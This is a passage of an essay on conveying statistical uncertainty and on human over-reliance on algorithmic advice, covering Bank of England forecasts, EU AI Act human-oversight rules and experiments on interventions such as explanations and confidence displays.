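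Pooling the first four experiments gives the effects below, in standard deviations:

| | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 (no clear effect) |
| Verbal statement | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range therefore reduces readers' trust very little, and less than a vague warning does. Readers may suspect that someone who admits uncertainty without measuring it is hiding something, or they may imagine a wider range than the real one.

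The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the rate seem slightly less certain (0.19 standard deviations) but had no detectable effect on trust in the number or the statisticians.

The results have held up fairly well since. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, ran an international experiment on Covid statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, and the pattern was similar for statistics about the future. Vague statements of uncertainty again lowered trust more, though this varied between countries.

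These experiments answer the worry about trust, but keeping trust high is not the same as preventing over-reliance. People should trust a number less if it is very uncertain. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some readers and doubled it for others, and the width made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Readers noticed the range but took little from its size, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. The word "estimated" on its own had no effect, which is a problem for the body of the Covid Inquiry's report because it relied partly on that word.

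Officials may have the same difficulty. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville gave staff from governments and development banks the results of programme evaluations and measured how their opinions changed. The staff gave too little weight to the width of the confidence intervals and responded more to good news than to bad.

A range is still worth printing, but readers seem to need a sentence that connects it to the decision, such as "At the top of this range, the scheme would exceed its budget by £100 million."

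### The Bank of England's conditional forecast

Giving a range with a forecast does not help a reader who has misunderstood what it forecasts. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets Bank Rate, which influences what people in Britain pay on mortgages and other loans. Its central forecast for inflation and growth has traditionally assumed that Bank Rate will follow the path financial markets expect. The forecast is therefore a projection of what would happen in a scenario based partly on market expectations.

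If markets expect Bank Rate to rise from 3 to 5 per cent, and the Bank projects that inflation would then fall well below its 2 per cent target, the committee is hinting that rates need not rise so far. Traders understand the hint, but a homeowner who sees the 5 per cent in a newspaper may well think the Bank intends to raise rates that far, and fix her mortgage at a bad rate.

In November 2022, markets expected Bank Rate to reach about 5.25 per cent. Using that assumption, the Bank of England projected a two-year recession, with inflation falling to zero after three years. It also published a projection with Bank Rate held at 3 per cent, in which the economy did better, but newspapers reported that the Bank expected the longest recession on record.

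The Bank of England later asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In his 2024 report he pointed out that the central forecast "is not a true (unconditional) forecast" and may not be the committee's best guess. He attributed the long recession largely to market rates that were higher than the committee probably expected. The Bank also assumes that the government will do what it has announced and nothing else. In February 2021 it projected high unemployment because the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of people who couldn't work during the pandemic, was officially due to end, although almost everyone expected an extension.

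Events after November 2022 are awkward for both sides. Bank Rate reached 5.25 per cent the following August, so the markets had a better idea of the peak than the committee's hints suggested. But Britain had only a short, shallow recession, so the projection was wrong even though its interest rate assumption was roughly right. Energy prices had fallen much further than the Bank assumed. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) tries to distinguish errors caused by such assumptions from errors in the Bank's models, which seems the right way to judge a conditional forecast.

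Market prices are an imperfect measure of what markets expect because they include a premium for risk, as Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, explains in the speech *Central reservations*. Investors who fear being wrong about interest rates want extra compensation, which raises the path implied by market prices above what they think is most likely. Taylor considers it reasonable to use this path in the forecast, because market prices affect what people pay to borrow, but not to present it as a prediction of Bank Rate. He says it has predicted rates very poorly over the past 20 years.

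### Scenarios beside the forecast

Bernanke recommended that the Bank make its central forecast less prominent and publish selected scenarios with it, such as different interest rates or a rise in energy prices. He also wanted the Bank to warn people clearly whenever its assumptions differ from what the committee expects, and to shorten the statement that accompanies each decision. Those statements averaged 920 words, about twice as long as other central banks'.

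A more direct solution is for the committee to publish its own expected path for interest rates and base the forecast on that. The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand do this. Staff at those banks told Bernanke that markets treat the path as a forecast rather than a promise, and sometimes disagree with it. He left the idea for later discussion, partly because the committee may not always want to commit itself. Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarised the reactions of academics and economists who follow the Bank, and found extensive discussion of whether it should publish its preferred path. More central banks have started to do so, according to *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements.

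The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. In April 2026, with a conflict in the Middle East pushing up energy prices, it published three scenarios and no central forecast, and none of the scenarios was the committee's best guess. This removes the risk that readers will mistake a projection for a forecast, but leaves them without a forecast. Taylor objects that nobody can construct a scenario without first deciding what it departs from, so the baseline still exists but the public can't see it. He expects commentators to supply their own baselines.

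The statement in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November is about 260 words long, in line with the advice about length. It says inflation "is now expected to rise to around 5%" by the middle of 2027 and should then fall, partly because monetary policy is still restrictive. It omits the assumed paths of interest rates and energy prices, which the older, longer statements included. Shortening has again removed some conditions, but readers can find them about a page later in a longer overview, which explains that the fall depends on energy prices, wages and demand.

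It is unclear whether the scenarios help people understand the Bank better, because there seems to be no published test of whether readers know what each one assumes. There is some evidence about fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes as a band that widens into the future. Bernanke advised the Bank to drop them because they received little attention and because the committee adjusted their width and shape without much data.

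*Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) found that fan charts conveyed both the forecast and its uncertainty better than the alternatives, such as dot plots and speedometers. The sample for this part was 300 members of the public and 75 experts, according to McMahon (2025). A further experiment followed 1,600 people through four stages. At first, a single number held people's inflation expectations in place very slightly better than a fan chart did. But when the forecast turned out wrong, people who had seen a fan chart kept more of their confidence and learned to expect more realistic amounts of uncertainty.

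This is a good reply to the complaint that nobody understands fan charts, but not to the complaint about how the Bank draws them. If the committee chooses a band's width by feel, even people who read the chart correctly will get the wrong width. The better remedy would be to keep the chart and base the band on past forecast errors.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

For AI systems, lawmakers have put more faith in a person who can step in. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including many that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do the overseeing must be able to:

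- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override it
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

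Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. So nobody can yet say how well Article 14 works.

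The weakest part of the article may be the duty to make people aware of automation bias, because there is little evidence that awareness is enough. Training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed advice, and warnings about biased writing assistants did not reduce their influence. In a 2025 paper on automation bias in the Act, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question whether the duty should fall mainly on providers, since much of the bias depends on the workplace. A software company can explain the problem in a manual, but it has no control over whether a caseworker gets 20 minutes for each file.

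### Green's argument

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require such oversight. Some forbid decisions made entirely by machine, some require that a person be able to override the machine, and some require that the person's involvement be "meaningful". Green makes two arguments against these policies.

Policies that require human review of model outputs have two problems. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and are poor at telling one from the other. The second is that the policies do harm by making people feel safe. An agency can justify adopting a dubious system because a person will check its outputs, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame that person.

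Suppose an agency's system decides 1,000 benefit claims a week and gets 30 of them wrong. A reviewer who checks them all in a 35-hour week has about two minutes per claim. If she catches a third of the errors and introduces none, 20 people a week still get wrong decisions that she has signed.

Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, a stage Robodebt would have had trouble passing. The public should then be able to review the justification before the agency goes ahead.

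Some evidence counts against Green's first argument. The hotline workers in Allegheny County did override faulty risk scores more often than correct ones, and the best tenth of the bail judges beat their algorithm. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues propose that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, enough understanding of the situation, control over her own behaviour (she isn't exhausted, for example) and the right intentions. The hotline workers met these conditions fairly well, partly because they had information of their own. The reviewer with two minutes per claim can't understand the situation well enough, however conscientious she is.

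Human review can serve purposes other than catching errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). A person can explain a decision, treat the applicant with dignity, take responsibility, or slow the process down. These purposes call for different jobs. Explaining decisions requires time with applicants, while finding errors requires the evidence the system didn't use. If a law requires "human oversight" without specifying which job the reviewer should do, the reviewer may not be equipped for either.

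Green's conclusion mostly holds despite these replies, because they describe when oversight works and he asks agencies to show that theirs does. An agency could run the test he wants fairly easily, by slipping some cases with known errors into the reviewer's queue and counting how many she catches. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test, though its use of the word "effectively" gives regulators some room to ask for one.

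### Thinking before looking

If telling people to be careful has little effect, changing the procedure might help. The best-known study of this is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away.

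Participants least liked the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people who already enjoy thinking hard. Waiting is also a practical problem. With a 30-second delay per case, a clerk who handles 200 cases a day would spend 100 minutes waiting, and her manager would probably soon switch the feature off.

Professionals who commit to an answer before seeing a model's output may also become too attached to that answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI system's help. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the system's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

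Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson found a similar problem with language models in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). Four hundred people solved logic problems or estimated quantities in pictures with an LLM's help. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain passages, and giving answers that left people to draw the conclusion themselves. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve *appropriate* reliance, because people also rejected good advice.

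Whether a remedy of this kind helps depends on how good the advice is. Take 100 yes-or-no questions on which a person and an AI system disagree. She normally accepts 80 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones, and a prompt to reflect lowers both rates by 20 points:

| The system is right in | Her correct answers without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of the 100 | 59 | 67 |
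| 50 of the 100 | 65 | 65 |
| 70 of the 100 | 71 | 63 |

A prompt that only makes people more sceptical helps if the system is usually right less often than they are when the two disagree, and hurts if it is right more often. Researchers who plant errors in half of the advice will therefore probably overestimate how well such a prompt would work in practice. The physicians who used CORA rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, so making them more sceptical would have been the wrong remedy.

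Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a second person settles disagreements. It avoids part of this problem because nobody has to judge advice about their own answer. But it needs two people for some cases, and the evidence for it comes from existing datasets.

### Explanations and confidence displays

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Explanations might have been expected to reduce over-reliance, since a reviewer who can see the AI's reasons should be able to spot a bad one.

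In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues report five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. A caseworker can check "The income limit is on page 14 of the manual" in a minute, but three fluent paragraphs about why an applicant is ineligible may take her longer to check than the application itself.

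The evidence on sources fits this account. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in a test of 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the LLM gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. The CORA result was less encouraging, since citations that seemed supportive were associated with people accepting wrong advice. Perhaps a source helps readers if they find that it doesn't support the answer, but misleads them if it seems to at a glance.

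Confidence displays show people which answers to check, but they are only as good as their confidence figures, which ordinary LLM prose doesn't supply. Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people overestimated the accuracy of LLMs' answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Unlike a general warning, this lowers trust in weak answers without lowering it in strong ones. The traffic light in the follow-up physician trial also drew attention to particular cases.

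Case-by-case signals look like the best of these remedies. But when a system is confident and wrong, the signal will mark its output as reliable, and users will then check it even less.

### Tests in working institutions

Few of these remedies have been properly tested in workplaces. Readers of a real news site saw the numerical ranges but had no decision to make. The Bank of England has changed what it publishes, but there was no comparison group. The evidence for waiting, reflective prompts, explanations and hedged wording comes from experiments, mostly with members of the public who had nothing at stake.

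*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes the closest thing to a workplace trial of having people form their own judgment before they see a model's output. At Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, clinicians wrote their notes as usual while an LLM checked them in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. At first, clinicians ignored many of the red signals, and the clinics had to coach them to respond.

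OpenAI, which made the underlying model, helped to run the study. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not clearly differ with and without the tool. The study only compared having the tool with not having it, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from letting the clinician go first, or how often a mistaken red light led a clinician to change a correct decision.

Swedish researchers tested a whole screening procedure in the MASAI study of over 105,000 women. An AI system sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist usually read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In results published in 2025, this procedure found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual two readers, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44 per cent less reading. The 2026 follow-up counted cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which a reader might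 have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI procedure and 1.76 without it, so the radiologists evidently did not miss more cancers by relying on the system.

Few institutions have 100,000 similar cases and a way to learn the right answer within two years. A benefits agency might have both if it audited a random sample of its decisions, but a ministry that asks a chatbot for a pensions strategy does not.
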